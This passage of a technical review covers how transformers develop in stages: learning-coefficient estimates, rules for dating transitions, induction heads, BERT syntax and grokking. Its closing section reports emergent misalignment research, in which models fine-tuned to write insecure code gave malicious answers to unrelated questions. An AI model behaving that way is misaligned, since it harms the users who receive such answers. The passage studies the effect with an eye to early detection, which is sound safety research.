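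The composition scores rose thousands of steps before the induction heads attended to the right tokens in LM4. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the foundations of the circuit were in place before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. That is true of induction, but some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token during LM2. In the toy models of Edelman and colleagues, weights also changed before attention did.

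So one LLC stage contains the first sign of a circuit, and a later stage contains its completion. If the start of composition counts as the structural change, that change happens in LM2 and the behavioral change happens in LM4. If the rise in the prefix-matching score counts instead, both changes happen in LM4. We can't tell from the LLC which marker is right.

### A fall that nobody has explained

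The LLC falls during LM3, which means the weights became freer to vary while the model was still improving. In the Bayesian example above, by contrast, it rose because a more complex solution replaced a simpler one. A lower coefficient at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues point out that ideal Bayesian inference would not be concentrated on the more complex of two equally good solutions in the first place. They suggest the fall may be related to interactions between heads, but leave the question open.

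Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, and its LLC fell too, between steps 400 and 900. In both models, the fall came before a bump in the loss. The one-layer model reached its best bigram score and started to use position at step 900, as the two-layer model did. But in the one-layer model this was the second boundary in the LLC curve, and they did not closely investigate the earlier one. So the same changes in behavior can occur with a different number of LLC stages.

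The fall in LM3 may also depend partly on the measurement. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC of the same two-layer model on several kinds of text. On children's stories and several human languages, the fall flattened out. On other texts, it moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to about 5,500–8,000. Wang and colleagues think a small change in the sampler's settings, which raised nβ from 23 to 30, is a likelier cause than the texts. Chen and Murfet's theory may explain why, since it predicts that as β increases, the estimate includes more of the contribution from rarer patterns, such as uncommon bigrams. The start of the fall moved by about 1,000 steps, half the length of the stage, which is a large error when comparing the dates of two changes.

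### The regression model

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on a numerical task. Each prompt contains up to eight examples of inputs x and outputs y, where x is a list of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The hidden weights in the sum change from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer them from the earlier examples. The LLC curve again divided training into five stages.

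| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | The model learned to predict zero, the best guess without any examples |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | It learned to use the examples in the prompt |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000 to 320,000 | It got worse on unusually large inputs, and many weights in its normalization layers shrank to zero |
| LR5 | 320,000 to 500,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

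All five stages appeared in each of five runs, with very little variation. However, LR2 lasts 39,000 steps, and several changes happen at different times within it, all between two pauses in the LLC. The ability to learn from the prompt emerges in the first half, and at first the model gets worse at using the later examples. By about step 23,000, it has stopped gaining from them but keeps getting better at using the first few. In the second half, the layer that encodes the inputs starts to lose one of its dimensions.

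The LLC falls in LR3 and LR4, plausibly because some scaling weights in the normalization layers become zero. These layers rescale the numbers that pass through the network, so when a scaling weight is zero, some of the weights after it no longer affect the output and contribute nothing to the coefficient. Hoogland and colleagues treat this explanation as a conjecture. The argument requires weights of exactly zero, and they do not know how close to zero a weight must be for the effect to appear. Other changes may also explain part of the fall.

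Curvature, a simpler measure of the loss surface, did not give the same stages. In the regression model, curvature statistics showed only one of the four boundaries. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that total curvature showed the transitions from LM1 to LM2 and from LM3 to LM4, but not the one from LM2 to LM3. This is some evidence that the LLC contains information that curvature does not, but the dates of the stages then depend on which measure is used.

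### One coefficient for each head

A single coefficient for the whole network cannot show which part changed, so Wang and colleagues estimated it for one attention head at a time, freezing all other weights during sampling. They call this the weight-refined LLC. They could also measure the loss on different text, such as computer code alone, which gives a data-refined LLC.

In the two-layer language model, the heads' curves started out similar and then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the heads' functions: previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token, induction heads, and heads that had memorized common phrases. The researchers had identified these functions separately, by disabling each head and checking which predictions worsened most, so the method did not guarantee the match.

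Wang and colleagues measured the LLC of each of the two induction heads on code, where variable names and fixed phrases often repeat. One head's curve bent and peaked several thousand steps later than the other's. To compare this with behavior, they disabled each head in turn by replacing its output with its average, then recalculated the token-loss difference across training to see what gain remained without that head. With either head disabled, the remaining gain came at about the time the other head's curve peaked.

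This is much more specific than matching a stage to a list of changes, because each head's structural date agrees with its behavioral date, and the dates differ between the two heads. It also shows that a change that looks smooth in the whole model can hide a lag between two copies of the same mechanism. The heads also came to specialize, with the later one more involved in patterns common in code, including punctuation and special characters. Wang and colleagues do not give a numerical error for the dates, so the comparison can be no more precise than "at about the peak".

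They also found changes in LM5, a stage that had looked empty. At step 8,500, a first-layer head helped predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, a second-layer head had taken over, and the first-layer head predicted "ago" only as the end of a word such as "Santiago". Similarly, a second-layer head that closes brackets came to rely on first-layer heads when the brackets were nested. The first-layer heads had lost some of the simple phrases they had learned earlier. So the network was still reorganizing after the usual markers of induction had settled. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined, which seems fair because Wang and colleagues describe particular heads, not the stage as a whole.

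### Larger models

The models discussed so far are tiny. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC during the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The LLC rose smoothly in all but the smallest models, those with 14 to 70 million weights. By Hoogland and colleagues' rule, a curve that rises smoothly without pausing has no stage boundaries.

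Large models may still have stages that these measurements missed, because the measurements started late. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. Pythia models see about 2 million tokens per step, so the first checkpoint comes after about 4 billion tokens. Xu's results put the first induction heads in Pythia 1B somewhere between 1 and 6 billion tokens, so much of that window may already have passed. Even an earlier start would have given only a few measurements in the window, because the public checkpoints after step 512 are 1,000 steps apart.

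Urdshals and colleagues tested whether the estimates are meaningful for models this large. They rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and found how few values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, a model with a larger coefficient has less room for error and needs finer rounding. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed increased linearly with the estimated LLC, with a fit of at least 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The estimates therefore track something real about the weights. But they are only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, which Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

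In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied the timing question directly, using all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia 1B. The task was to close nested brackets of several kinds in the right order. They first identified 26 of the model's 144 components (heads and MLP layers) as the circuit for this task, without using any measure of the loss surface. They then measured how constrained each component's weights were and how much the predictions changed when they disabled that component.

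Ji and colleagues first measured the total steepness of the loss around a component's weights. From one checkpoint to the next, changes in steepness correlated with changes in the effect of disabling the component. The typical correlation was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement, after controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when they compared each component's steepness with the typical effect across the whole model, so most of the agreement came from a trend that all components shared. Fischer's shoe-size example has the same problem, but here the researchers measured how much of the correlation the shared trend explains.

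Their second measure, which is closer to the learning coefficient, counts the directions in which moving the weights raises the loss appreciably. This measure was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated with the changes in effect at 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit, but at only 0.09 for the 26 components in the circuit. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components became more important by having a stronger effect along directions that already mattered, which increases steepness but not the number of directions counted. If this holds more widely, the learning coefficient would be good at detecting a new part of a mechanism but poor at detecting the growth of an existing one.

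They also examined the standard sampler. With its usual settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so its estimate doesn't really measure the immediate neighborhood in which the coefficient is defined. But changes in this estimate correlated at 0.46 with how accurately a simple linear formula could predict the distance to the last unclosed bracket from the model's internal vectors, a structural marker that none of the strictly local measures followed. The usual LLC estimate may follow the development of some structures for reasons the theory doesn't explain.

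Bracket matching is a poor test of sudden change because Pythia 1B learns it gradually and only in part. At the end of training, it chose the correct closing bracket about 60% of the time, and most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. The results may not extend to ordinary text. At the final checkpoint, the correlation between a component's estimated LLC and the effect of disabling it was 0.64 on the artificial strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

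## How precisely can the timing of two changes be compared?

Researchers use a limited set of checkpoints to estimate when a network changed. The estimate depends on how they measure the change, which rule they use to locate it on the resulting curve, and whether they count training in steps or tokens. A claim that structure changed before behavior can therefore hold under one set of choices and fail under another.

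### Gaps between checkpoints

If two jumps happen between the same pair of checkpoints, either could have come first. If they fall in neighboring intervals of 1,000 steps, we know the order, but the lag could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 2,000 steps.

Wide gaps between checkpoints also make coincidences more likely. Fifteen checkpoints divide a run into 14 intervals. If each jump is equally likely to fall in any of them, two unrelated jumps share an interval 1 time in 14. But if both must come early, say in the first five intervals, the chance rises to 1 in 5.

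The chance that two unrelated jumps fall in the same interval between checkpoints also depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. Olsson and colleagues saved checkpoints of their full-scale models at doubling step counts, so the last interval covers half the run, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If each jump is equally likely to happen at any step, the chance is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, or about 1 in 3.

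Testing many markers makes a chance match even more likely. With 14 equally likely intervals and ten unrelated markers, there is a 52% chance that at least one marker jumps in the same interval as the change being studied. Repeating the run from different starting weights helps little, because if two unrelated changes each happen at a predictable step and coincide in one run, they will coincide in the others too.

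### Rules for dating a change

A typical marker stays flat, rises and levels off. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study of how a language model learns grammar, date the change at the point of sharpest acceleration. At each step t, they take the marker's gain over the next Δ steps and subtract its gain over the previous Δ steps. The date is the t that maximizes

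[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, instead fit three connected straight lines to the curve, one each for the flat start, the rise and the plateau. They date the change to the point where the first line meets the second. Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier used the first point where the marker passed a fixed threshold.

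Suppose a marker rises from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve, the standard S shape, with its midpoint at step 1,000 and a scale of 50 steps:

f(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 1,000) / 50))

| Dating rule | Step | Share of the rise completed |
|---|---|---|
| First knot of a three-line fit (outer lines flat) | about 870 | 7% |
| Sharpest acceleration | 934 | 21% |
| Halfway point, which is also the steepest | 1,000 | 50% |
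| 99% completion | about 1,230 | 99% |

These rules are easy to confuse. Aoyama and colleagues describe the rule in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* as the sharpest slope, but on this curve the sharpest slope comes 66 steps later than the date the formula gives.

The plateau rule that Hoogland and colleagues applied to the LLC marks the flat stretches before and after a change but doesn't date the change itself. A logistic curve's slope never reaches zero, so where the change starts and ends depends on how small a slope counts as flat. The change runs from step 818 to step 1,182 if the cutoff is a tenth of the steepest slope, and from step 701 to step 1,299 if it is a hundredth.

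If a researcher dated structure by sharpest acceleration and behavior by 99% completion, they would find a lag of about 300 steps between two identical curves. Using the same rule for both markers solves this only if the curves have the same shape. Suppose a second marker has the same midpoint as the first but a scale of 100 steps, so it takes twice as long to rise. It reaches its sharpest acceleration at step 868, which is 66 steps before the first marker does, but it reaches 99% completion at about step 1,460, which is 230 steps after. Both markers reach their halfway points at the same step.

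The acceleration rule also depends on Δ. With a Δ of 500 steps, ten times the scale of the first curve, the date it gives moves from step 934 to about step 730. Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a Δ of 5,000 steps, which is short compared with the 20,000 to 30,000 steps over which the loss drops in their study.

### Metrics with thresholds

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many "emergent abilities", which language models seem to acquire suddenly as they get larger, come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the argument, accuracy and exact match jump, while underlying measures such as the probability of the correct token improve smoothly with scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) models this effect with an underlying score z that grows with the model's scale s as z = a log s + b. A benchmark records 1 if z is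 above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so its result jumps even though z grows smoothly.

The argument was about models of different sizes, but it also applies to checkpoints of one model, where a metric can create a false lag. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer, and the model's chance of getting each token right rises in a straight line from 0 at step 1,000 to 1 at step 2,000. That chance reaches one half at step 1,500. If the tokens are independent, the chance of an exact match, with all ten tokens right, is the tenth power of the chance for one. It reaches one half at step 1,933, when the chance for one token is 0.933. The two measures reach one half 433 steps apart, though both describe the same predictions. If a structural marker rose alongside the token probability, measuring behavior by exact match would make it look as if the structure changed first.

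Later work found that scoring thresholds do not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints from the middle of training on multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous metrics: the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the choices. All three metrics improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This result is less informative about timing, because loss usually falls more and more slowly, so an improvement spread over many steps can look sudden when plotted against loss.

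The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also lists tasks on which performance jumps under continuous metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. Chen and colleagues still saw their transitions when they switched to continuous metrics, and also when they plotted results against the overall size of the weights instead of training steps.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with different random seeds and scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens, rather than by exact match. This score changes smoothly as long as the individual losses do. When the models were tested on adding longer numbers than they had trained on, the runs still fell into separate clusters. So the choice of metric alone did not create the split between runs that had learned the skill and runs that had not.

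### Steps, tokens and logarithms

A logarithmic axis can also make steady progress look like a jump. If a marker rises in a straight line over 50,000 steps, 80% of its rise falls in the last fifth of a logarithmic axis that runs from step 10 to step 50,000. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, avoided this by using a linear axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million weights on Shakespeare and found that several vocabulary statistics shifted together as words replaced random fragments, though the loss curves showed no transition.

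Within one run, the number of tokens per step is usually fixed, so counting in tokens instead of steps only rescales the time axis. Between runs, the choice of unit can reverse which run appears to change first. Aoyama and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of text sequences in each training step, and the context size, the length of each sequence in tokens. With a context size of 1,024, induction heads formed after about 3,200 steps at a batch size of 16 and after about 810 steps at a batch size of 512. The larger batch took about a quarter as many steps, but each step used 32 times as many tokens, so its heads formed after about eight times as many tokens (430 million compared with 53 million).

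Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights on a billion tokens each. They saved 30 checkpoints per run, most of them early, and added six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They dated the formation of induction heads by the first knot in the highest prefix-matching score of any head. From 35 models, they estimated a formula for U, the number of steps at which the heads form, where B is the batch size and C is the context size:

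U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000 and the two factors in the denominator are about 2.79 and 73.5, so U is about 2,800 steps. Each step processes 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so 2,800 steps process about 46 million tokens.

The measured average across three runs with different random seeds was 3,200 steps, about 15% higher than predicted. The typical spread between seeds was about 7%. Checkpoints in this part of training are 10 million tokens apart, or about 610 steps, so the prediction is off by less than one interval. Fitted lines can have a knot between checkpoints, but they cannot recover the curve's true shape there.

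Adding model size to the formula did not improve it. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed dates in tokens, but this is partly because tokens per step, which affects both dates, ranged from about 500 to 2 million in their runs. Predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit is a harder test, and the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale, depending on which models they left out.

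For Pythia 1B, the formula gives a date of about 0.8 billion tokens. That is compatible with Xu's range of 1 to 6 billion, because the first knot marks the beginning of the rise, while Xu's rule requires several heads to be strong. The dates for OLMo 1B are harder to reconcile. Aoyama and colleagues excluded the OLMo models because they thought the first checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, probably came after the transition, but Xu dated OLMo 1B's induction heads to between 10 and 23 billion. Either Xu's rule gives a much later date than a first knot would, or OLMo 1B does not follow the formula.

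Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on text with more or fewer repeated word pairs. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise faster but did not significantly move the first knot. With a fixed threshold, the researchers would have assigned later dates to models whose scores rose more slowly, and might have concluded that repetition affects when the heads start to form.

### Do four measures of induction move together?

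Aoyama and colleagues measured induction in four ways on the same runs. The prefix-matching score and logit attribution apply to individual heads. Logit attribution is how much a head's output directly raises the score of the correct token. Accuracy and mean rank apply to the whole model's predictions on repeated random text. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly, and mean rank is the average position of the correct token when the model orders its vocabulary from most to least likely.

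In the plotted example, from a model with 125 million weights, all four measures change abruptly at around the same time, but accuracy rises slightly after the other three. The correct token can climb from last place among 50,257 to second without affecting accuracy, but this climb changes the mean rank. The lag in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that structure changed before behavior, because mean rank, which measures behavior from the same predictions, does not show it.

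Accuracy can also miss a change altogether. At a batch size of 512, the model seemed, from its accuracy curve, not to have learned the task, but its mean rank improved abruptly.

If a single cause determined when all four measures change, a change in the training settings should shift the timing of each by the same proportion. Aoyama and colleagues fitted their formula separately to each measure. The table shows the exponents and how much sooner, in steps, each fitted formula predicts the change if the batch size is quadrupled.

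| Measure | Exponent of B | Exponent of C | Reduction in steps with a batch four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | −0.37 | −0.62 | 40% |
| Logit attribution | −0.38 | −0.65 | 41% |
| Mean rank | −0.49 | −0.47 | 49% |
| Accuracy | −0.59 | −0.80 | 56% |

The two head measures shift almost equally. Mean rank differs somewhat, but its 95% confidence intervals overlap with those of the prefix-matching score for both exponents. Accuracy is the exception, since its interval for batch size (−0.71 to −0.48) does not overlap with the prefix-matching interval (−0.45 to −0.29).

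The lag therefore depends on the settings. With a context size of 1,024 and a batch size of 16, the fitted formulas put the prefix-matching change at about 2,900 steps and the accuracy change at about 9,200, more than three times as late. With a batch size of 128, the changes come at about 1,300 and 2,700 steps, so the accuracy change is only about twice as late. "Slightly later" describes one plot and is not accurate in general.

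Shared timing therefore passes the test for three measures and fails it for accuracy. A common cause is still possible, because accuracy improves only once the heads are strong enough to put the correct token first, and the training settings may affect both when the heads start to form and how long they take to become that strong. Mean rank provides a fairer test, though its confidence intervals are wide enough to allow a real difference.

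### Tests from catastrophe theory

Psychologists looked for ways to recognize a stage transition without relying on a single date. Some used catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smooth changes in a system's conditions can produce sudden changes in its state. In *Stagewise cognitive development*, Van Der Maas and Molenaar used it to derive common criteria for the discontinuities that Piaget had proposed. These include spurts in development and test scores that cluster around two values with few in between.

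Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, applied such tests to a small neural network that learns the balance-scale task. A child doing this task sees weights hanging at different distances on either side of a scale and says which side will go down. Younger children consider only the number of weights. Older ones also consider distance when the numbers are equal. The researchers repeated earlier simulations of this development and found no evidence of stage transitions. The same analyses had found such evidence in children, and the researchers concluded that networks of this kind could not reproduce that result. Hoogland and colleagues cite this paper for the idea that networks develop in stages, though it found no evidence that they do.

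Thirteen years later, Schapiro and McClelland's *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* compared the network with data from 314 children aged six to ten. One test presented a series of problems with equal weights, in which the difference in distance first grew and then shrank. Some children switched to the correct answer when the difference became large, then switched back only at a smaller difference than the one that had prompted the first switch. This pattern is called hysteresis, and researchers had treated it as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous transition. Seven children showed it, and another 26 showed a sudden jump, meaning that they switched and never switched back.

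The original network's scores on the problems given to the children clustered around two values, but it could not show hysteresis or sudden jumps because its weights and everything else in it stayed fixed during the test. Schapiro and McClelland then added random noise and let the network adjust its attention to weight and distance in response to its own answers. The extended network showed hysteresis in 2.0% of test sessions, compared with 2.2% of children, and sudden jumps in 5.2%, compared with 8.3%. It still learned through many small weight adjustments, and most of its improvements during a session were partial. Schapiro and McClelland concluded that incremental change can produce the signs that others had taken as proof of a discontinuity.

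## Does internal structure change before behavior?

A network could build part of a mechanism before it can use it. For example, the heads of an induction circuit began to connect thousands of steps before they attended to the right tokens. If internal changes reliably came first, researchers could predict a new ability before any test detected it. They have reported early internal changes in syntax learning, grokking and fine-tuning, and have also found an ability that fades late in training. Each internal change might really come first, or it might only appear to because the internal measure is more sensitive than the behavioral test.

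### Syntax in BERT

Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a transformer that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained it three times, each from different random starting weights.

Their structural marker is based on grammatical links between words. In "birds build ugly nests", for example, "ugly" depends on "nests" and "nests" depends on "build". Some BERT heads attend mostly along one kind of link, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. For each kind of link, Chen and colleagues picked the head that matched it best and treated the word that head attended to most as its prediction. The marker is the share of correct predictions on 1,000 news articles.

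The behavioral marker is accuracy on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score about 50%.

In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention spiked as this drop began, at what Chen and colleagues call the structure onset, and then leveled off. The loss kept falling, and the grammar scores began to rise sharply only later, at what they call the capabilities onset. The network's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its internal vectors vary, fell for most of training but rose between the two onsets.

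However, only performance on the grammar tests lagged behind the change in structure. The loss began to drop steeply at the structure onset, and scores on most tasks in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests given to the model after a little extra training, began to improve then too.

Thresholds did not create the jumps, since the continuous versions of both markers also changed abruptly. The size of the lag is less certain because it depends on the acceleration rule and on the gaps between checkpoints, which widened during training. Five public BERT runs agree with the general picture, but both changes happen within the first 20,000 steps, and the checkpoints are too far apart to show which came first.

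Chen and colleagues compare their result to a chess task in which smaller language models steadily improved at proposing legal moves and larger ones suddenly became able to find a checkmate in one move. A checkmating move has to be legal, so that order is a measurement sequence in Brainerd's sense. The grammar test doesn't require a model to have syntactic heads, so their finding is stronger than the comparison suggests.

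### Suppressing the syntactic heads

A lead in time does not show that the grammar scores depend on the heads, and one comparison suggested that they might not. Across 25 public BERT models trained from different random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and either grammar scores or loss. They then intervened in training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (strongest attention between each pair of linked words, summed over all pairs)

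A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three runs of each kind.

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | GLUE score | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

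With the penalty on throughout, neither onset clearly appeared and grammar accuracy reached only 0.67. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because guessing gives 0.5 and the penalized models still made about 70% of the gain over guessing that ordinary models made. They also acknowledge that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities. Rewarding syntactic attention left grammar accuracy unchanged and made the loss much worse.

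The best evidence that the order is not a coincidence is that when Chen and colleagues moved the structure onset earlier or later, the capabilities onset still came after it. If the two changes were unrelated and merely happened at predictable steps, they would not have kept their order. In the rewarded runs, grammar scores began rising sharply before syntactic attention had leveled off, so the grammar gains may need only a certain amount of it. The penalty may also have affected something closely related to syntactic attention, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

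The penalized models also learned a competing strategy. Their loss began to fall sharply at about step 6,000, well before the drop in ordinary training. To find out why, Chen and colleagues hid one word in passages of different lengths and measured how well the models predicted it. The penalized models improved first on long passages and then on progressively shorter ones, and their attention depended less on how close a word was. Chen and colleagues infer that these models relied on the meaning of distant words rather than nearby grammar.

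The network seems able to use only one of these strategies. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, syntactic attention appeared sooner and spiked higher than usual. The model was also slightly better at 100,000 steps, but longer training erased the advantage. When they kept the penalty on well past step 6,000, the spike shrank and finally disappeared. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the transition to the other strategy produced the worst models. Monitoring a single structural marker can miss a real change, as it would have at step 6,000, when the model improved but syntactic attention did not reflect it.

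Barez and colleagues describe a similar order when models learn facts. Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in performance, before performance improved rapidly.

### Grokking

Grokking allows the most direct test of whether internal structure changes before behavior, because researchers know what the finished mechanism does. In the standard task, a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 97, so 60 and 50 give 13, the remainder when 110 is divided by 97. A typical experiment trains on 30% of the 9,409 possible pairs and tests on the rest. The network soon gets nearly every training pair right and almost every new pair wrong. It stays that way for thousands of steps, then abruptly gets nearly all the new pairs right.

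In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network does this. It represents each number as an angle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. For example, on a clock face with 97 positions, moving 60 positions from 0 and then 50 more ends at position 13. The network uses several such clocks that run at different speeds.

Nanda and colleagues turned this account into progress measures, which are structural markers that change smoothly as a mechanism forms, and calculated them for earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues recount that the general solution grew gradually throughout the plateau. Test accuracy jumped when that solution was complete and the network lost its memorized answers. One explanation is that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, favors the general solution because it needs smaller weights than memorization to do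 the same job.

Accuracy can stay flat while a general solution grows inside the network. Suppose that, on a new pair, the memorizing part of the network gives a wrong answer a score of 10, and the growing general solution gives the right answer a score of g. The network picks the answer with the higher score, so it gets this pair wrong until g passes 10. But its loss on the pair falls steadily, from about 10 when g is 0 to about 5 when g is 5. Measuring only accuracy would therefore make behavior appear to lag behind internal structure when the loss shows no lag. This effect can't fully explain grokking, because the test loss also stays high during the plateau and then drops sharply.

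Nanda and colleagues built their progress measure from the finished solution. This is a weakness, because any measure of resemblance to the end state has to rise by the end of training. How early and gradually their measure rose is still informative.

### Structure first in 95 runs

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, asked whether the delay in grokking is the time the network takes to form the right structure. Howe trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97 in 95 runs of up to 50,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs) each.

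Howe tracked two structural markers. The Fourier share measures how far the network's representations of the numbers concentrate on a few frequencies, as the clock solution requires. The cluster gap measures how much more alike the internal vectors of new pairs are when the pairs have the same sum than when their sums differ.

According to Howe, structure came first in all 95 runs, meaning that no run reached 95% test accuracy before one of the two markers had passed a threshold. But 44 of the runs never reached 95%, so only the other 51 could have broken this rule. None of them did, but the rule favors structure. Either marker could satisfy it, and the cluster gap needed to reach only 0.05, whereas accuracy had to stay above 95% for three evaluations in a row. Structure could therefore appear to lead even if the curves rose together. Howe also reports that the cluster gap led by thousands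 of epochs, which unequal thresholds alone are less likely to explain, but this was in runs whose training directly rewarded clusters.

Those runs were part of the main experiment, in which Howe manipulated the internal structure by adding a second loss. This loss pulled together the internal vectors of training pairs in the same group and pushed apart those of pairs in different groups. Some runs grouped pairs by their sum, which is the structure the task needs. Others grouped them by their difference, which is the wrong answer but calls for the same clock-like representations. Still others used random groups of the same sizes, which a network can only memorize.

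| Type of run | Runs | Runs that generalized | Median epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10 | 10 | 19,950 |
| Grouped by sum | 30 | 22 | 24,400 to 33,325, depending on the strength of the added loss |
| Grouped by difference | 15 | 14 | 25,200 |
| Grouped at random | 20 | 0 | None within 50,000 |
| Ordinary training with enlarged weights | 15 | 0 | None within 50,000 |

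(The remaining five runs used Grokfast, a method that amplifies slow trends in the weight adjustments. All five generalized.)

The added loss made the weights two to three times larger than usual, and larger weights alone delay grokking. As a control, Howe copied the growth in weight size from the grouped-by-sum runs into ordinary training. None of the networks in these enlarged-weights runs generalized, while networks with a useful grouping generalized despite their large weights.

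Whether a network with large weights could generalize depended on the content of the added structure. In a companion experiment, Howe grouped numbers into bands by size. This structure is coherent, but clock-like representations cannot express it, and only 1 of 15 runs generalized.

The evidence that structure controls the *length* of the delay is weaker. Grouping by sum produced the fastest run in the study, which took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training from the same starting point. But 8 of the 30 grouped runs stalled, while every ordinary run generalized, and only the strongest setting sped up the typical run. When Howe kept the sum groups and also held the weights at a small constant size, all ten runs generalized, typically 8.6 times sooner than ordinary training. However, holding the weights small is already known to shorten the delay, so this speedup can't be attributed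 to structure alone.

### How long is the lead?

Other grokking studies report very different lead times for internal change, partly because they date the change in behavior differently. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes a marker that needs no knowledge of the finished solution except the correct labels. Using the network's internal vectors for test examples, it divides the average squared distance between the centers of different classes by the average squared spread within a class. The ratio rises when examples with the same answer draw together and those with different answers move apart.

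Golwala flagged a structural change when this ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, and dated generalization to the first check with more than 95% test accuracy. In all eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the flag came before generalization. The lead averaged 950 steps, with a spread of 250 steps. Generalization took about 5,100 steps on average, so the lead was nearly a fifth of that time. The overall size of the weights, another structural marker, crossed its threshold about 450 steps after generalization.

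The lead may partly reflect the rules used to date the two changes. An accuracy of 95% is near the end of the rise, while 2.5 times the starting value may be near the beginning. If both markers followed the same S-shaped curve and took about 800 steps to go from 10% to 90%, dating one at 10% and the other at 95% would by itself give a lead of about 950 steps.

*Less is More* (2025) measured intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which neighboring internal vectors vary, in a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 197. In runs that generalized, the dimension dropped just as test accuracy began to rise. Whether the internal change came first therefore depends on the point of comparison, since the drop coincided with the start of the rise but came before test accuracy reached 95%. The drop is also useful because the researchers calculated it from the training examples alone.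 Accuracy on those examples was nearly perfect in every run, so it could not show which networks would generalize.

The lead also varies with the task. Golwala measured a lead of about 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division, and 14,800 out of 20,200 steps for combining rearrangements of five objects. In that last task, the size of the weights also crossed its threshold 12,600 steps before generalization, although it lagged in multiplication, so it has no fixed place in the order. The two markers in the rearrangement task changed 2,200 steps apart, at steps 5,400 and 7,600. Golwala's discussion makes this gap look like 7,000 steps because it treats the 12,600-step lead as the date of the change.

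### Fine-tuning that spreads misbehavior

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. It is a useful test of whether internal changes can give early warning, because the training is short and developers would want to catch the behavior.

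Edward Turner and colleagues simplified the experiment by freezing the original weights and training a small adapter. In its simplest form, the adapter has one vector that reads from the model's internal state and one that writes to it. Models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. The researchers also reported an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction, which they linked to the start of misaligned behavior.

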